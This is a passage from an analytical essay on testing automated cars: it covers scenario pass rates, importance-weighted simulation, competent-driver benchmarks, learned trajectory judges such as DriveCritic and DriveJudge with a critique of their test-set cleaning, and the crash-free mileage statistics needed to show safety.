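| Joining a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Crashed in 6.7% of runs (40 cases) |

The number of cases changed in three of these four situations, so the table is poor evidence that the software got better at some things and worse at others. The number of cases matters because the pass mark is strict. A car that crashes at random in 1 per cent of runs has a 30 per cent chance of passing a situation with 40 cases, but only a 5 per cent chance with 99.

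The 2026 version also rates each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The software passed the test in which a car drifts over from the next lane, but it drove aggressively beforehand in 51 per cent of runs. It overreacted to 81 per cent of cut-ins, and in 71 per cent of runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. The Dutch assessors who took over from a car because it left long gaps would probably have objected to this waiting too.

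None of the 14 situations involves overtaking a cyclist, and only the one with a traffic light was meant to test obedience to traffic law. A car could therefore pass all 14 and still routinely break Rule 129.

### Making rare events common

The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into full simulated traffic. Because dangerous events are rare, the program makes them more frequent and then corrects for this by giving each drive x a weight:

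W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here p is the probability of the drive in natural traffic, and q is its probability in the test. Suppose cyclists swerve in one pass out of 10,000, and the test raises this to one in ten. Each crash after a swerve then counts as p/q, or a thousandth, of a crash. If the rider swerves in 100 of 1,000 simulated passes and the car hits the rider in 20 of them, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or two in 100,000 passes. Without the higher swerve rate, the developer would see one crash in 50,000 passes on average. The estimate depends on the assumed rate of one swerve in 10,000 passes. If real cyclists swerve ten times as often, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

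From about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times their figure for human drivers of 3.00 crashes per million miles. Some of the crashes happened on roundabouts, where the software had priority under the right-of-way rule and did not slow down for drivers who were clearly not going to stop.

The factor of a thousand is rough. The simulated crash count includes collisions at under 5 mph, many of which would probably never appear in Michigan's crash records, the source of the human figure. On the other hand, the researchers gave the software the true positions of all road users, which rules out crashes caused by poor perception, and they left out laps on which it got stuck.

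The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, which matches Michigan records, and Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. But they had tuned those drivers' lapses of attention to the same records, so the match was to be expected. Crash data from a different city would be a better check.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on the real track, with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases, five in each of two situations. A car that fails a quarter of such cases at random would have a 6 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. They meant only to show that their method works with real vehicles.

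### The competent driver as a pass mark

When another car cuts in so late that nobody could have stopped, it would be unfair to fail the automated car for crashing. The tester needs a line between crashes that a competent driver would avoid and crashes that nobody could. Experts draw this line by assuming a reaction time t and a braking rate b. If the car is closing in on the other vehicle at speed v, the driver can avoid a crash only if the time-to-collision at the cut-in is at least:

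t + v / (2b)

The test becomes easier when experts assume that a competent driver reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a modelled driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs a time to collision of at least 1.2 seconds to avoid a crash. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds. If a car cuts in with a time to collision of 2 seconds and the automated car hits it, the crash counts as a failure under the first model but not under the second.

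UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, sets a minimum following distance for each speed and a threshold time-to-collision for cut-ins, according to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023). The paper describes a version of the regulation that covers motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes.

Another benchmark, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a defensive driver who brakes gently and early to avoid braking hard later. Its developers built it to separate preventable cut-ins from unpreventable ones. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) applies the model to lane changes that driver-assistance systems made in live traffic. The study also compares the distances with the critical distance in UN rules and measures how hard the driver behind actually braked. The researchers expected this braking to differ from the model's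 prediction, because drivers temporarily accept smaller gaps after a lane change.

A benchmark can set a higher standard than ordinary driving, which includes people looking at their phones. Waymo, for instance, has compared its cars with a model driver who is never impaired and always watches the traffic conflict. A developer who uses such a benchmark should describe it as a chosen standard, not as a measurement of how people drive.

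These models are also of little use when the car is behind the cyclist, because they are used to judge whether a driver could have reacted in time to a hazard that someone else created. If the car squeezes past the cyclist, the mistake is the decision to pass, and even the fastest reaction may not make up for it.

### Scoring careful and competent driving

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) want to test more than crash avoidance. They point out that a car that parks across two spaces is safe but not competent. From sources such as the Highway Code, they derive ten characteristics of a good driver: awareness, discernment, adaptability, patience, anticipation, caution, roadmanship, responsiveness, communication and coordination.

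Their framework works like a spreadsheet. Each row is a skill, such as responding to a passer-by who directs traffic after a crash, and each column is one of the ten characteristics. The cells contain measurements with pass marks. In the passer-by example, the vehicle's response time could measure responsiveness, and its stopping distance could measure caution. The evaluator combines the measurements into a score for each situation and then into one for the whole vehicle.

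For overtaking a cyclist, the "patience" cell might contain the time the car waits before it pulls out, and the "caution" cell might contain the space it leaves the cyclist. These measures would catch faults that a collision count misses. But Reddy and colleagues have not tested the framework, and they would take the thresholds from "optimal driving data", which assumes that somebody has already decided which drives are optimal. Combining the cells into one score also raises the problem of choosing weights again. With a simple average, a car that scores 10 on nine characteristics and 0 on caution gets a 9.

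### Automated judges

Driving examiners can judge a whole drive without tallying scores, and two examiners in the same car usually agree. But examiners cannot watch all of the millions of drives that a simulator produces, so developers have begun to train models to evaluate them.

Researchers often use a rule-based score called EPDMS, which multiplies the results of strict checks, such as avoiding collisions, by a weighted average of softer ones, such as lane keeping and progress. Human drivers lose points under EPDMS when they move over slightly to get round a stopped vehicle. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of four-second trajectories from such situations, each made up of a human's recorded drive and an alternative. They then trained a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to pick the better trajectory in each pair.

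DriveCritic agreed with the human label on 76.0 per cent of 1,166 test pairs, and EPDMS on 41.4 per cent. The comparison puts EPDMS at a disadvantage because Song and colleagues chose the kinds of scene in which they had seen it fail. The labels also came from one person, the paper's main author, who preferred the recorded drive in 78 per cent of pairs. A judge that could recognise the recorded drive and always chose it would therefore have beaten DriveCritic. Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed DriveCritic's verdict in 18 per cent of pairs.

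Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, divide the work differently. A vision-language model looks at four video frames and decides which of seven rules are useful for judging the scene, but ordinary code calculates how well the car kept each rule. For the softer rules, the score is:

score = Σ gᵢwᵢsᵢ / Σ gᵢwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the car's score on rule i, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and gᵢ is 1 if the model marks the rule as useful and 0 if not. The program multiplies the result by the scores for collisions, driving off the road and driving in the wrong direction, unless the model has excluded those rules.

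Suppose the car crosses the solid line to pass the cyclist and scores 0 for driving direction and lane keeping, but 1 for everything else. The whole drive gets 0 if the model keeps the rule on driving direction, and 1 if it sets both rules aside. The code's calculation is exact, but the score depends on how the model interprets the scene, and the model would have to determine from four frames whether the cyclist was doing 9 mph or 12.

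To train the model, Sun and colleagues had people label 10,732 stretches of human driving as reasonable or not. If a stretch labelled reasonable scored badly on a rule, they marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene. This makes sense for lane keeping when a driver steers around a parked lorry. But they treated time-to-collision the same way, so if the annotators approved of a dangerously small gap, the rule that would have caught it was marked as irrelevant in the training data.

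On a separate test set, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable drive higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for EPDMS. At its best threshold, DriveJudge classified 84 per cent of drives correctly, while calling every drive reasonable would have been correct for 77 per cent.

### What cleaning the test pairs removed

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, after manually removing those they considered ambiguous, such as two safe drives that differ only in whether the car creeps forward or stands still. This reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862. DriveJudge matched the human label on 82.8 per cent of the remaining pairs and DriveCritic on 76.3 per cent.

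The published counts suggest that the cleaning was far from neutral. The original test set had two kinds of pairs:

| Difference between the drives | Recorded drive preferred | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping and progress | 608 | 55 |
| Progress only | 304 | 199 |

The cleaning removed 304 pairs, exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the recorded drive, which was always the slower one in that group. The score of one baseline also suggests that these were the pairs removed. That baseline picks whichever trajectory is closer to the recorded drive, so it always picks the recorded drive itself. It was right on 608 of the 862 cleaned pairs (70.53 per cent).

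The EPDMS results are also consistent with this. EPDMS always scores the faster drive higher when two drives differ only in progress, so it got all 304 of those pairs wrong. After the cleaning, its agreement rose from 41.4 to 56.5 per cent, about as much as removing those pairs would produce.

This could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that every pair in which slower driving won on progress alone disappeared. The faster drive would be the right answer in all 199 remaining progress-only pairs. A judge that always preferred progress could do well on these pairs, but it would also prefer passing the cyclist to waiting. Sun and colleagues also cleaned the training pairs, reducing them from 4,564 to 3,597. They give no result for DriveJudge on the original test set, so readers can't tell how much of its lead over DriveCritic comes from a better design.

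### When the same experts write the rules and grade the result

If the same six instructors write the clearance rule, label the training clips and grade the trained car, their approval shows only that the car drives the way they think it should. If they all wrongly believe that one metre is enough, the car will learn to leave one metre and they will give it full marks.

DriveCritic's annotator refined a guideline while labelling the test pairs. Song and colleagues then had GPT-5 label the harder training pairs using instructions distilled from that guideline. DriveCritic's 76 per cent score on the test pairs therefore partly measures how well the model learned one person's guideline. Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a reward in future. A developer who does so will need a different judge to check the trained agent, because the agent will have learned to score well on DriveJudge.

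A second panel that has not seen the rules can catch the first panel's mistakes only if its members don't share them. A panel that includes regular cyclists and an injury researcher is more likely than six more instructors to object to a one-metre gap.

An outside body can also withhold the test scenarios from the developer. The scenarios lose some of their usefulness each time the developer sees a result and adjusts the car. The Driving Intelligence Test reduces this problem by randomising the traffic on every lap, though a developer who knows the simulator can still tune the car to the behaviour of the simulated drivers.

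For blind rating, the developer mixes the agent's drives with human ones, shows them all in the same graphics and doesn't tell the raters which is which. Without blinding, raters who have just watched the car crash may prefer more cautious driving, as Dandekar and colleagues found. The raters shouldn't see the reward function either, because someone who knows about the 1.5-metre threshold will look for it and may miss that the car pulled out just before a bend.

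Crash and injury data are the only remedy here that doesn't replace one opinion with another.

### The distance needed to show a low crash rate

The trouble with crash data is that they accumulate slowly. If a car crashes at random r times per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below r, the developer needs a crash-free distance for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

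n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

At the Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, the car needs to drive a million miles without a crash. Fatal crashes are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles on average in America, so the car needs 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover a million miles in ten weeks and 300 million in 60 years.

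A good car will often fail a test that allows no crashes. A car twice as safe as the average human driver has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the million miles without a crash. A test that allows crashes must cover more miles. A car 20 per cent safer than human drivers needs about 18 million miles, during which it would crash about 43 times, to have a 50 per cent chance of proving that it is safer.

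Reddy and colleagues consider it intractable to use national crash statistics to prove an improvement before the cars are on the road. Liu and colleagues try to address this by simulating the rare events, which replaces most of the driving with assumptions about how people behave. Both positions are reasonable, and a large operator such as Waymo can check the simulated estimate later by collecting millions of miles of driving, which a small developer cannot do. Waymo was open to the public in ten American cities in early 2026, according to Liu and colleagues.

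A fair comparison also has to account for driving conditions and differences in reporting. A fleet that avoids snow and motorways will probably have a different crash rate from the average driver even if it drives no better. Companies may report every scratch, while people often don't report minor bumps to the police.

An overall crash rate also contains little information about cyclists. If human drivers hit a cyclist once in a million passes, the developer needs three million passes without a collision to show that the car does better. At one pass every ten miles, that takes 30 million miles. If the developer retrains the policy halfway through, perhaps to stop it from waiting too long behind slow riders, the first 15 million miles measure only the old policy.
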